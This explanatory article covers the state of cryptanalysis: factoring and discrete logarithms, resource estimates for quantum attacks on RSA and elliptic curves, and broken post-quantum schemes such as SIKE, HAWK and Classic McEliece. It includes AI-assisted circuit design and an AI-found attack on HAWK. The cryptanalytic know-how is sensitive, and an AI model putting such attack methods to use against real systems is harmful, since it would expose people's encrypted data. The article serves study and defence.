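A proof that factoring is hard would also show that P differs from NP, as would a proof that one-way functions exist. So far, the only evidence that factoring is hard is that no one has found a fast and practical algorithm, as Arjen Lenstra wrote in a survey of factoring methods. A quantum computer could factor in polynomial time with Shor's algorithm, so the problem has structure that some machines can exploit.

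### The discrete logarithms that fell in 2013

A new idea can suddenly make a hard problem easier, as the related discrete logarithm problem shows. The task is to find the exponent in a calculation with remainders. For example, the power of 3 that leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 17 is the fourth, since 3^4 = 81 = 4 × 17 + 13. The exponent is hard to find when the numbers are large, and several public-key schemes depend on this difficulty.

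Some of them replaced ordinary numbers with polynomials whose coefficients are remainders on division by a small prime such as 2 or 3. Mathematicians call these number systems fields of small characteristic. In 1984 Don Coppersmith found an algorithm for the prime 2, with a running time of the same form as the number field sieve's, including the exponent 1/3. Nobody improved on that exponent for almost thirty years.

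In early 2013 Antoine Joux and, independently, a group in Dublin found a way to construct relations instead of searching for them. In a field with *q* elements, the polynomial *x*^*q* − *x* is the product of (*x* − *a*) over every element *a*, so all its factors have degree one. Substituting other expressions for *x* yields as many factored relations as an attacker needs. That June, Razvan Barbulescu, Pierrick Gaudry, Joux and Thomé used the same identity to reduce the logarithm of any polynomial to logarithms of polynomials half its degree. Repeating the step soon leads to polynomials of degree one, whose logarithms are easy to find. The running time is quasi-polynomial: for an *n*-bit field, it grows roughly as *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*.

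In 2012 a Japanese team needed about 100 core-years to compute a discrete logarithm in a 923-bit field. In May 2013 Joux computed one in a 6,168-bit field in under 550 core-hours, though that field had a convenient form. Computers had hardly changed in the meantime. One scheme that its designers had rated at 128 bits of security turned out to have about 59.

At a security conference that August, speakers warned that RSA might become unusable within about five years. It didn't, because the discrete logarithm breakthrough relied on the identity for *x*^*q* − *x*, a special feature of polynomials with no known counterpart for ordinary integers. The best exponent for factoring is still 1/3, as it was in 1990. Decades without progress on the discrete logarithm were a poor guide to how close a breakthrough was, and the same could be true of factoring. But nobody knows whether the integers have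 any feature that would make a similar breakthrough possible.

### What AI systems have done on factoring

By early December 2026, no AI system had published a faster way to factor a single RSA modulus of the size used in practice. AI agents helped Lu write and tune his code, and Claude helped Weis, but both men used the known algorithm.

AI systems have made more progress on forging signatures. To sign a message with RSA, the owner applies the private exponent to it, and anyone can check the result with the public one. In October, researchers at the University of California San Diego and the French institute Inria published a way to forge signatures without factoring the modulus, building on a 2007 method. The attacker first needs the key's owner to process a very large number of chosen values without padding, the formatting that standard signatures add. According to Хакер's *Новая атака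 снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026), the attack on a 1024-bit key took 1,380 core-years, compared with an estimated 500,000 to 1,000,000 for factoring it. The researchers wrote all their code without AI.

Google DeepMind's AI agents, in a project with researchers from the same two institutions, then attacked padded signatures. *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026) reports that they found padding gives no protection if the attacker controls about half or more of the signed block. Their attack on 1024-bit keys is 1,600 times better than the best previously known. They also found a way to factor many keys of the same length together, which takes 30 times less work for each additional 1024-bit key than earlier techniques did. Neither result threatens 2048-bit keys.

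On 25 November Google published a more theoretical result by Cogentic, a system of AI agents. Estimates of the number field sieve's running time depend on an unproved assumption, and the best bound proved without one dated from 1992. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) reports a claimed proof by Cogentic of a bound with the same exponent as the sieve, 1/3, but a constant of 105 instead of the sieve's 1.92.

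For a 2048-bit key, that bound comes to about 2^6,400 operations, far more than it would take to try every divisor. If we take both formulas at face value, the bound doesn't beat the 1992 guarantee until the number has about 60 trillion bits. If the proof holds up, an AI will have improved what mathematicians can prove about factoring without making factoring any faster. Google had not yet released the files that would let others check the proof by computer.

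### Two false alarms

In March 2021 Claus Schnorr, a respected German cryptographer, posted a paper on factoring whose summary claimed that it "destroyes [sic] the RSA cryptosystem" (quoted in Asecuritysite's *Our Cybersecurity Foundation Is Crumbling?*, 2021). He proposed finding relations by searching for short vectors in a lattice. He estimated that factoring an 800-bit number would take fewer than 10^11 operations, which a laptop can do in minutes.

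That made the claim easy to test. Schnorr could have published the factors of an unsolved challenge number, but he didn't. Léo Ducas, a lattice specialist, implemented the method and found that it produced relations far too rarely to support the estimate.

Chinese researchers revived the idea by proposing to run part of Schnorr's calculation on a quantum computer. They factored a 48-bit number, which an ordinary laptop can do almost instantly, and said that 372 quantum bits would be enough to break RSA-2048. Ali Kaafarani, head of the cryptography firm PQShield, objected in Tech Monitor's *Have Chinese scientists really cracked RSA encryption with a quantum computer?* that they had counted the quantum bits but ignored the running time.

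The alarm of November 2026 began with a blog comment by Scott Aaronson, who wrote on 24 November that he had heard many rumours that OpenAI or Anthropic had a polynomial-time factoring algorithm, and that he didn't know how much to believe them. He later crossed the comment out and, according to *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026), asked people not to cite it as confirmation. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) reports that, four days after the comment, an app developer posted that a lab had cracked 2048-bit RSA. Elon Musk replied that he had heard the same from a few people, and Germany's cybersecurity agency opened a review.

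By then the rumour had turned into a much stronger claim. A polynomial-time algorithm may still be too slow to break any real key. IlSoftware.it's *L'AI ha davvero violato RSA?* gives the example of an algorithm whose running time grows as the tenth power of the key length. For a 2048-bit key, that would mean 2^110 operations, not far below the 2^112 that the number field sieve needs.

The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had seen the forthcoming Anthropic result, said on 30 November that it did not concern RSA. He posted a hash of the paper's title so that he could later prove he had seen it. Within an hour, someone else posted a title about quantum algorithms for lattices that produced the same hash. The papers Anthropic released that day were about lattices. Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne told Information Age that there had been little reason to keep them secret for so long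 while false reports spread.

A lab that could factor 2048-bit numbers could prove it without revealing its method by publishing a factor of RSA-2048, which is a challenge number as well as a key size. Anyone could check the factor with a single division, as people did when Lu posted a factor of RSA-260 online. Nobody has published a factor of RSA-2048. That doesn't prove that no such method exists, since a lab might keep one secret, but the rumours of November gave no evidence of one.

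## RSA and elliptic curves on a quantum computer

Nobody has found an algorithm that can feasibly factor 2048-bit numbers on an ordinary computer. Peter Shor published one for quantum computers in 1994, but no attacker has a quantum computer large enough to run it on numbers that size.

### Factoring 21 with Shor's algorithm

Shor's algorithm turns factoring into a search for a period, the interval at which a sequence repeats. To factor 21, pick a number that shares no factor with it, say 2, and write down the remainders that its powers leave on division by 21:

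2, 4, 8, 16, 11, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

The sequence repeats every six steps, and 2^6 leaves a remainder of 1, so 2^6 − 1 is a multiple of 21. Because 6 is even, we can split this number in two:

2^6 − 1 = (2³ − 1) × (2³ + 1) = 7 × 9.

Since 21 divides the product of 7 and 9 but divides neither number, it must share a factor with each. Euclid's algorithm finds these factors, 7 and 3.

Some starting numbers fail. The powers of 4 repeat every three steps, and an odd period can't be halved. The powers of 5 have period 6, but 5³ + 1 = 126 is a multiple of 21, so it doesn't reveal the factors. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a product of two odd primes a random starting number works at least half the time, so a few attempts are enough.

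An ordinary computer can do all of this quickly except find the period. For a 2048-bit modulus, the period is usually so long that no computer could list the powers until they repeated.

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can hold many values at once, each with its own amplitude. Nine qubits can hold all 512 exponents from 0 to 511. The machine calculates the remainder of 2^*x* for every exponent *x* in one pass. Reading all the qubits at this point would give one random exponent and its remainder, which an ordinary computer could also calculate.

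Suppose the machine measures only the remainder and gets 2. The qubits then hold only the exponents that produce 2, which are spaced six apart: 1, 7, 13, 19 and so on. The quantum Fourier transform makes this spacing measurable. For each possible output *c* from 0 to 511, every remaining exponent *x* contributes a small arrow, turned through *xc*/512 of a full circle. The amplitude of *c* is the sum of these arrows.

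Each arrow points 6*c*/512 of a circle further around than the one before. For *c* = 85 the rotation is 510/512, almost a full turn, so the arrows point in similar directions and add up. For *c* = 100 the rotation is 1.17 turns, so the arrows spread around the circle and cancel. The sums are large only near multiples of 512/6, so the measurement gives 0, 85, 171, 256, 341 or 427 nearly four times in five.

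If the result is 427, an ordinary computer finds the fraction closest to 427/512 with a denominator below 21. That fraction is 5/6, and its denominator, 6, is the period. A result of 171 gives 1/3, but 2³ doesn't leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 21, so the computer tries multiples of 3 until it reaches 6. A result of 0 gives no information about the period, so the quantum computer has to run again.

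The number of steps a quantum computer needs to break RSA grows roughly as the cube of the key's length, so longer keys offer little protection. According to *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025), going from 2048 to 4096 bits takes about twice as many error-corrected qubits and six times as many operations. On an ordinary computer, the same change multiplies the work by more than a billion.

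### Elliptic curves and the limits of the method

Shor's algorithm also finds discrete logarithms. In the last section's example, the secret exponent is 4, because 3^4 leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 17. If *a* rises by 4 and *b* falls by 1, the remainder of 3^*a* × 13^*b* on division by 17 stays the same, because the extra 3^4 makes up for the missing 13. The remainder therefore repeats with a two-part period, (4, −1), whose first number is the secret exponent.

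Elliptic-curve schemes, which protect much web traffic and Bitcoin, use a rule for adding points on a curve instead of multiplying remainders. The private key is a number *k*, and the public key *Q* is a fixed point *P* added to itself *k* times. The function *aP* + *bQ* repeats with period (*k*, −1), so the same procedure reveals the private key.

On ordinary computers, the best known attack on a well-chosen curve takes exponential time. A 256-bit curve therefore offers 128 bits of security, about the same as 3072-bit RSA, according to *Space-Efficient Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Resource Estimation* (2026). The shorter key makes the curve easier to break on a quantum computer. Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that a run against a 256-bit curve takes about a thirteenth as many of the most demanding operations as a run against RSA-2048. One run is usually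 enough to break the curve, compared with about ten for RSA.

Shor's algorithm works because factoring and discrete logarithms can each be turned into a function that repeats exactly, which lets the amplitudes for wrong answers cancel. It doesn't speed up hard problems in general. Nobody knows such a function for the travelling salesman problem or AES. For these, the general quantum method is Grover's search, which gives a much smaller speed-up. The lattice problems behind the new public-key standards have some regular structure, but nobody has found a way to use it to break the standards.

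### Physical qubits and logical qubits

Factoring a 2048-bit number takes billions of operations, and today's qubits fail far too often to complete them. Engineers therefore plan to combine many physical qubits, the devices on the chip, into one logical qubit that rarely fails.

The simplest error-correcting code stores a bit as three copies. Comparing the first copy with the second, and the second with the third, shows which one has flipped without revealing the bit's value. Qubits need this kind of check because measuring their value would destroy the superposition. They also undergo phase flips, which change the sign of an amplitude and require a second set of checks.

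The surface code, the best-studied quantum code, carries out both kinds of check on a square grid of physical qubits. Its strength depends on its distance, which is roughly the number of qubits along one side of the grid. If the physical qubits are reliable enough, the logical qubit's error rate falls exponentially as the distance increases, while the number of physical qubits grows only with the square of the distance. In a simplified example in *Resource Estimation via Efficient Compilation of Key Quantum Primitives* (2026), each logical qubit requires 729 physical qubits, so the 4,096 logical qubits for RSA-2048 require about three million.

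Gidney calculates how reliable the logical qubits must be, assuming that 1,600 of them run for 12 hours with a million rounds of checks per second. This gives about 7 × 10^13 opportunities for an error. If the probability of an error at each opportunity is 10^−15, about 93 percent of runs finish without one. Achieving that error rate takes a surface code of distance 25, with 1,352 physical qubits for each active logical qubit. Idle logical qubits can be packed more densely, at 430 physical qubits each.

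Published estimates also count Toffoli gates, operations that flip one qubit if two others are both 1. Quantum arithmetic is built from these gates, which are resource-intensive because the surface code needs specially prepared qubits, called magic states, to perform them.

### The falling estimates

In 2019 the standard estimate for breaking RSA-2048 was 20 million physical qubits running for eight hours (Gidney and Ekerå, *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*). It assumed a flat grid in which each qubit connects only to its neighbours, one error per thousand operations and one round of error checks per microsecond. Six years later, Gidney reduced the number of qubits to under a million with the same assumptions, so the twentyfold reduction came entirely from better algorithms and error-correcting codes.

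Much of the reduction in qubits came from a method that Clémence Chevignard, Pierre-Alain Fouque and André Schrottenloher published in 2024. The machine works with remainders after division by many small primes instead of one 2048-bit number, and it keeps only the leading digits of the result. This reduced the number of logical qubits from about 6,200 to 1,399. The original version needed two trillion Toffoli gates, which Gidney cut to 6.5 billion.

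But Gidney's machine takes about five days rather than eight hours. Multiplying qubits by running time gives 160 million qubit-hours for the 2019 design and 107 million for his, a reduction of only a third. Most of the saving in qubits therefore comes from running the machine for longer.

Gidney wrote that he saw no way to cut the number of qubits tenfold again without changing the hardware assumptions. Later estimates changed them. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) estimates that breaking RSA-2048 would take under 100,000 qubits and about a month, assuming the same error rate. It relies on codes that pack many logical qubits into a shared block, which requires connections between distant qubits.

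In October, Pappalardo and colleagues at the French company Alice & Bob published the newest full estimate, 22,593 qubits and 3.14 days. Their machine would use cat qubits, which are designed to make bit flips extremely rare, so the code would mainly have to correct phase flips. The algorithm is nearly the same as Gidney's, with 1,433 logical qubits and about seven billion Toffoli gates. Almost all of the fortyfold reduction in physical qubits from Gidney's estimate comes from the assumed hardware and the codes suited to it. The whole machine would have about 16 physical qubits per logical qubit, compared with about 640 in Gidney's.

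The best 2023 estimate for breaking 256-bit elliptic curves was about nine million qubits in a photonic machine. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, lowered the estimate to under 500,000 qubits on a flat grid, running for 18 to 23 minutes. Half of the calculation depends only on the curve, so a machine could do that half in advance and finish 9 to 12 minutes after receiving a public key. Their circuits use fewer than half as many Toffoli gates as the earlier design, so better algorithms account for much of the reduction.

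The group, mostly from Google, withheld the circuits but published a zero-knowledge proof that lets others check that circuits of the stated size exist without seeing them. Other researchers soon produced compact circuits of their own. According to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026), the best circuit submitted by late July for the central step, adding two points, used 1,151 logical qubits.

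Machines that can link distant qubits could be smaller but slower. Neutral atoms held by lasers can be moved next to one another, so any two can interact, but operations on them take about a hundred to a thousand times as long as on superconducting chips. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain et al., 2026) estimates that 26,000 atoms could break a 256-bit curve in a few days.

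| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Running time | Assumed hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | Flat grid, 0.1% error rate |
| Gidney | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week | Flat grid, 0.1% error rate |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture* | RSA-2048 | Under 100,000 | About a month | Distant links, 0.1% error rate |
| Pappalardo and colleagues | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Cat qubits, 0.05% phase-flip rate |
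| Babbush and colleagues | 256-bit curve | Under 500,000 | 18–23 minutes | Flat grid, 0.1% error rate |
| Cain and colleagues | 256-bit curve | 26,000 | A few days | Movable atoms |
| Pappalardo and colleagues | 256-bit curve | 29,588 | 62 minutes | Cat qubits, 0.05% phase-flip rate |

The designs in the table that need the fewest qubits aren't necessarily the easiest to build. Babbush and colleagues argue that half a million qubits on a flat grid may be more feasible than fewer than 100,000 in the Pinnacle design, where each qubit connects to ten others and there is not yet an efficient way to decode errors.

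### The machines of late 2026

No existing machine comes close to these requirements. Heffernan (2026), whose company sells post-quantum software, lists 98 qubits for Quantinuum's Helios and 120 for IBM's Nighthawk r2 in the survey *Quantum Computing in November 2026*. The California Institute of Technology has trapped 6,100 atoms in a single array, but the array is not a working computer (UA.News, *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days*).

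The error rates are also too high. On Helios, an operation on two logical qubits fails about seven times in 100,000, so a calculation would typically go wrong after about 14,000 such operations. Google has demonstrated the method of preparing magic states that Gidney's estimate relies on, but with about one error in 10,000, whereas Gidney assumes one in ten million.

Cat qubits have the largest gap between assumption and experiment. The headline estimate assumes that a qubit goes about 100 years without a bit flip. Heffernan reports that the best peer-reviewed measurement with quantum control is 22 seconds, and that Alice & Bob's preliminary results reach 44 minutes on a single qubit. Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that the attack would still work if bit flips came about once an hour, but that extra error correction would raise the total to about 45,000 qubits. Alice & Bob's largest error-correction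 chip has 12 qubits.

Companies plan to close these gaps quickly. IonQ aims for 10,000 physical qubits in 2027. IBM and Quantinuum plan to have fault-tolerant machines in 2029, which would correct errors faster than the errors build up. A first fault-tolerant machine could still be far too small to break a key.

### What a superintelligence could add

The reductions in the table came from better circuits, better codes and different ideas about hardware, and none required anyone to build a larger machine. A superintelligence could continue to improve all three by thought and simulation, and AI systems have already begun to contribute.

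In October 2026 Anthropic, with researchers from Harvard and the company QuEra, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had redesigned eight quantum routines. Claude wrote each design as a program, and a separate program checked it and calculated the resources it needed. According to The Vanguard USA's *Claude designs leaner quantum circuits in Anthropic study*, seven of the designs needed both fewer qubits and fewer Toffoli gates than the best published ones.

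The eighth routine is part of the attack on elliptic curves. Adding two points requires a kind of division, which takes different branches depending on the numbers. A quantum circuit must be reversible, so it can't simply discard intermediate results. Earlier designs therefore used extra qubits to record which branches they had taken. Claude took 53 hours to find a way to reconstruct this record from the numbers. People gave it the task and occasionally prompted it to think more broadly.

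One of Claude's designs has one-seventeenth as many gates as the earlier circuit with the fewest qubits, and 12 percent more qubits. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Rewriting The Quantum Race Before The Hardware Is Ready* explains that this doesn't make the attack 17 times faster than the best alternative, because other circuits already used fewer gates but many more qubits. The work is a preprint, and nobody has run the circuits on quantum hardware.

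Other projects have produced similar gains. Heffernan reports that by September, ECDSA.Fail, an open collaboration between researchers and AI agents, had cut the resources needed to add two points on a curve by 86.1 percent, as measured by its benchmark. In *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026), AI agents helped write computer-checked versions of the quantum attacks on RSA-2048 and a 256-bit curve. Researchers have also used AI to search for better error-correcting codes. In 2024, AlphaQubit, a neural network from Google DeepMind, identified errors more accurately than the leading conventional decoders, but it was too slow for real-time use on a superconducting machine.

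Today's machines couldn't break a key even if their qubits were flawless. The most compact published circuits for a 256-bit curve need about 1,100 logical qubits, too many to fit on 120 physical qubits. A superintelligence would have to find an algorithm that needed about a tenth as many, or have a larger machine built. Such an algorithm shouldn't be ruled out, because researchers had widely assumed that factoring an *n*-bit number takes at least *n* logical qubits until Chevignard and her colleagues showed in 2024 that little more than half as many are enough.

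Building a larger quantum computer involves making the chips, cooling them, connecting them and finding out why they fail. An ordinary computer can simulate many error-correcting codes, but it can't simulate every quantum interaction among thousands of qubits, so engineers have to measure how a real device behaves. Claude's circuits avoided this problem because an ordinary computer could check them. *Claude Mythos 5 самостоятельно разработал квантовые схемы* (2026) notes this condition as a limit of the approach. A superintelligence could choose better experiments and run many of them in parallel, so it might build a code-breaking machine years earlier than people would, but it would still have to wait for each chip to be made and tested.

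### When the machine might exist, and the deadlines for replacing RSA

According to Heffernan, the Global Risk Institute's latest survey asked 26 experts how likely it is that someone will build a quantum computer that can break RSA-2048 in 24 hours or less. They put the chance at 28 to 49 percent within 10 years and 51 to 70 percent within 15. These are the most optimistic results in the survey series about the prospects of building such a machine.

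Governments have set deadlines without waiting for the experts to agree. In its June 2026 memo, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), the White House budget office tells US federal agencies to replace the key exchange in their most important systems by the end of 2030 and the digital signatures in 2031. The remaining systems are to follow by 2035. NIST's draft plan would discourage RSA and elliptic curves after 2030 and forbid them after 2035.

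The memo doesn't cover national security systems, which follow a separate schedule from the National Security Agency (NSA). It requires post-quantum algorithms in most new equipment from 2027 and a full transition by 2035. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wants organisations to have a plan by 2028, move their most important systems by 2031 and finish by 2035.

Gidney doesn't expect a large enough quantum computer by 2030, but he supports NIST's dates because he would rather not have security depend on slow progress. During the transition, a system can combine an old key exchange with a post-quantum one, so an attacker has to break both.

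### Traffic recorded today

Encrypted messages are already at risk from future quantum computers, because an eavesdropper can record a connection's opening exchange and everything that follows. Once a quantum computer can break that exchange, the eavesdropper can read the whole session without breaking the secret-key cipher that protects it. If a website switches to post-quantum encryption in the meantime, that protects new connections but not those already recorded.

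Whether this matters depends on how long a message must stay secret. A medical record sent in 2026 may still be sensitive in 2041, and the surveyed experts think a code-breaking machine will more likely than not exist by then. Signatures don't carry the same risk, because forging a login from 2026 would be useless years later. They only have to be replaced before the machine exists, though replacing them can take longer than replacing encryption because more parties have to coordinate.

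Decrypting everything would still take a long time, because modern web connections agree on a new secret for each session and the attacker must usually attack each session separately. At 18 minutes per key, one machine could open about 29,000 sessions a year. Some older connections sent the session's secret encrypted under the website's long-term RSA key. For those, factoring one modulus would open every session recorded under that key.

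According to Heffernan, Europol reported in October 2026 that the threat is real but that it had found no clear evidence of systematic, large-scale collection of encrypted traffic to decrypt later. Such evidence would be hard to find because traffic can be copied without disturbing it. The recordings would also be vulnerable to any method later found for ordinary computers, so a superintelligence that discovered a fast factoring algorithm could read old RSA traffic without a quantum computer.

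## SIKE, HAWK and Classic McEliece: post-quantum proposals that were broken or weakened

The schemes meant to replace RSA and elliptic curves must withstand both ordinary and quantum computers. Since 2016 NIST has invited cryptographers to propose such schemes and to attack each other's proposals over several rounds of review. SIKE, HAWK and Classic McEliece all survived at least two rounds but later turned out to be weaker than the reviewers had thought. People broke SIKE in 2022 without help from AI. The attack that ended HAWK came from an AI model, and Anthropic published it in July 2026. The next month, researchers assisted by AI weakened the case for Classic McEliece, which is based on a 1978 scheme.

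### SIKE and a theorem from 1997

David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed the method behind SIKE in 2011. It relies on isogenies, which are maps between elliptic curves that preserve the rule for adding points. The simplest isogenies link each curve to a few neighbours, so the curves form a vast network. To establish a shared secret, two people start at the same public curve. Each takes a secret walk through the network and publishes the curve where the walk ends.

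The isogeny problem is to find a walk between two given curves. In the smallest version of SIKE, one of the walks has 137 steps with three choices at almost every step, so there are about 2^217 possible walks. An attacker who searched from both ends until the searches met would still have to visit about 2^109 curves.

To compute the shared secret, each person repeats their own walk from the other's endpoint. They need to know which directions there correspond to the original ones, so each also publishes where their walk sends two particular points.

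Those extra points were the weakness. In July 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, of KU Leuven, connected them to a theorem Ernst Kani published in 1997. Mathematicians can glue two elliptic curves together to make a surface, and Kani's theorem gives the conditions under which a map from such a surface leads to one that splits into two curves again. Castryck and Decru guess the first steps of the secret walk and use the published points to construct a chain of these maps. The last surface splits if the guess is right and almost certainly doesn't if it is wrong.

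An attacker on SIKE can confirm the secret walk a step or two at a time, so a few hundred tests replace the search through 2^109 curves. AES doesn't allow this, because a nearly right key looks no better than a wrong one. Castryck and Decru's program recovered a key for the smallest version of SIKE in 62 minutes on a single processor core, and they later reduced this to about ten minutes. The largest version took about 21 hours.

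NIST had advanced SIKE to a fourth round of evaluation less than a month earlier. Christophe Petit had shown in 2017 that the extra points made certain variants of the scheme easier to attack, which gave reviewers some warning. But Kani's theorem came from a part of geometry that few cryptographers knew, and 11 years passed before anyone applied it to the scheme. The isogeny problem without the extra points is still unbroken.

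### The hidden symmetry in HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme published in December 2022. Its security depends on disguising a very simple lattice, the square grid. In two dimensions, the grid consists of all points with whole-number coordinates. We can reach every point by combining the steps (1, 0) and (0, 1), or by combining (5, 3) and (3, 2). Suppose the owner keeps the second pair secret and publishes only the squared lengths of its steps, 34 and 13, and their dot product, 21, which together fix the angle between the steps.

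An attacker has to find the combinations that have length 1, because these are the axes of the grid. Twice the first step minus three times the second has squared length

4 × 34 − 12 × 21 + 9 × 13 = 1,

so it is one of them. Anyone who knows the axes can find the grid point nearest to any target by rounding its coordinates, and HAWK's signatures depend on this ability. The search is easy in two dimensions, but the lattice for HAWK-256, the smallest version, has 512. The time that the best known methods need grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

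Symmetries can make the search easier. A square grid looks the same after a reflection that swaps its two axes. The reflection leaves one diagonal line in place and reverses the other, so it separates the plane into two one-dimensional parts. HAWK's designers had allowed for the symmetries that anyone could see in their lattice. In 2025 Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles proved that knowing one more symmetry would let an attacker work in a lattice with about half as many dimensions. According to The Hacker News' *Claude AI Just Cracked a Post-Quantum Test Scheme* (2026), they said that this did not affect HAWK at the time because nobody knew how to find such a symmetry.

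Claude Mythos Preview combined two well-known symmetries of the number system that HAWK uses, then used them and the public key to construct a second lattice. The missing symmetry of the first lattice is one of the shortest vectors in the second. Saarinen (2026) explains in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, an August workshop talk, that the attack then only has to solve short-vector problems in *n*/2 + 1 dimensions, or 129 for HAWK-256.

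| Version | Earlier estimate | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2^64 | 2^38 |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 |

The designers offered HAWK-256 as a deliberately weak target for attackers. The new estimate of the work needed to break it is about 67 million times lower than the old one, and Anthropic's program is expected to take about three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores. The program produces a working substitute for the private key, signs a message with it, and checks the signature with the official software. Estimates for the full-size versions, HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024, are measured in logic gates. Breaking either remains far out of reach, but the estimate for HAWK-512 is now well below the 2^143 gates that NIST uses as the reference for its lowest security level.

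Claude found, developed and checked the attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't a lattice specialist. According to Anthropic, the researcher's advice was limited to project management, such as how to keep track of ideas and which software libraries to use for checking. Several copies of the model worked in parallel. One rejected the key idea as infeasible, but another pursued it and persuaded the first that it worked.

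Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK from the NIST competition the next day. Doubling the size of the keys would have restored HAWK's security but removed much of its advantage over rival schemes, which was its small, fast signatures. "Basically, HAWK is dead," said Sophie Schmieg, a post-quantum specialist at Google, in Samaa TV's *Anthropic AI helps uncover fatal flaw in quantum-resistant HAWK algorithm*.

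HAWK had passed two rounds of review over about two years, and researchers had come close to finding the same attack. Saarinen points out that HAWK's team knew most of the ideas behind it. Cong Ling, who works on attacks of this kind, wrote to NIST's public forum that his group had published a related way of halving the dimension earlier in 2026. He called the new attack a historic moment in which AI had beaten humans at cryptanalysis.

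Ling's group had also proposed a much stronger attack in June, which would have broken HAWK in polynomial time if four unproved assumptions held. Saarinen spent two days implementing it with the help of AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In the smallest test, a step the attack relies on succeeded in 17 of 2,467 attempts. When he doubled the dimension, it failed in all 51 attempts. He traced the failure to the fourth assumption and published his refutation ten days after the attack appeared. By the end of July, AI had also found a different attack on HAWK that worked.

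The attacks on SIKE and HAWK both came from connecting already published results. AI models are well equipped for this kind of discovery because they have read far more of the literature than any one reviewer. It doesn't require them to invent new mathematics, and neither case is evidence of how well they would do when the missing piece hasn't been published.

### Classic McEliece

In 1978 Robert McEliece built a public-key scheme from error-correcting codes, which add redundant bits to a message so that the receiver can repair damage. The receiver chooses a binary Goppa code, a type of code with a fast repair method, and publishes a scrambled description of it. The sender uses this description to encode a message, then deliberately flips some of the bits. Only the receiver knows the structure needed to repair them. To anyone else the code looks random, and nobody knows a fast way to correct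 many errors in a random code.

Classic McEliece is the modern version. With its smallest parameters, an encoded message has 3,488 bits, 768 of them redundant, and 64 of the bits are wrong. An eavesdropper who found 2,720 positions without errors could usually recover the message by solving linear equations. But a random choice of 2,720 positions avoids all 64 errors only about once in 2^143 attempts. Cryptographers have spent decades refining this guessing method, but it still takes an estimated 2^151 bit operations for the smallest parameters and 2^287 for the largest.

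Jafarzade Mojaveri and Khosravi (2026), in *The McEliece Cryptosystem After Nearly Five Decades*, note that McEliece's original parameters are now too small and that cryptanalysts have broken several variants with smaller keys. The version with binary Goppa codes and large parameters has resisted every practical attack.

An attacker could also try to recover the hidden code from the public key, which would let them decrypt every message sent with that key. Until the summer of 2026 this looked hopeless. In June, the Classic McEliece Team's *Notes on recent speculation that a mceliece348864 key-recovery attack* (2026) responded to a claim that such an attack would take "only" 2^610 operations on the smallest parameters. The designers compared the claim to a long line of enthusiastic papers about algebraic attacks, including one from 2002 that described its methods as a threat to AES. Later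 that month, Hemmert's *Key recovery for the McEliece cryptosystem using higher-order vanishing* (2026) improved on the earlier key-recovery attacks, but the number of operations required was still well above the scheme's intended security level.

In August, *Quasipolynomial Cryptanalysis of the McEliece Cryptosystem* (Ghoshal, Ishai and colleagues, 2026) lowered the estimates much further. Its method treats each column of the public key as a point. For a Goppa code, all the points lie on a hidden curve. The attacker sets one point aside, finds polynomials that vanish in a suitably strong sense at all the others, and checks whether they also vanish at that point.

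A polynomial of degree at most 10 in one variable that is zero at 11 points must be zero everywhere. Similarly, a polynomial that is zero at enough points of the hidden curve must be zero along the whole curve, including at the point set aside. A random matrix has no hidden curve, so the check often fails. Repeating it with other columns makes the answer almost certain.

This method is a distinguisher: it can tell a Classic McEliece key from a random matrix but can't read a message. *A New Classic McEliece Distinguisher Undercuts Generic Decoding* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that it would take an estimated 2^114 to 2^124 bit operations and 13 to 380 exabytes of memory (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Ivezic stresses that it violates none of the designers' claims, because they never said that their keys look random. Ghoshal and colleagues also outlined a way to decrypt messages, but it rests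 partly on a conjecture, and they couldn't test the whole method even on a small binary Goppa code.

Within two weeks, Vedenev (2026) proposed a way to extend the distinguisher to recover the private key, in *Extending Distinguishing to Key Recovery for Subfield Subcodes of GRS codes*. The polynomials contain information about the shape of the hidden curve near the column that was set aside. Vedenev reconstructs that part of the curve and uses it to recover the rest of the secret.

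Within days, Apon (2026) objected in *An Algebraic-Geometry Lower Bound against the ePrint:2026/1747 McEliece Key-Recovery Attack*. Vedenev had assumed that each additional column would supply many new equations, but in experiments the last columns supplied only one each. Apon calculated that an attack on the largest parameters would therefore need more than 259 columns and over 2^1500 operations. Vedenev later changed the method and says Apon's objections don't apply to the revised version.

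Saarinen (2026), in *Bit Operation Cost of "Holdout" Key-Recovery Attacks Against Classic McEliece*, made a separate and more cautious estimate.

| Estimate | What the attacker achieves | Bit operations |
|---|---|---|
| Refined guessing | Reads one message | 2^151 to 2^287 |
| Ghoshal and colleagues | Recognises a public key | 2^114 to 2^124 |
| Saarinen | Recovers the private key | 2^127 to 2^145 |
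| Vedenev, revised | Recovers the private key | 2^90 to 2^101 |
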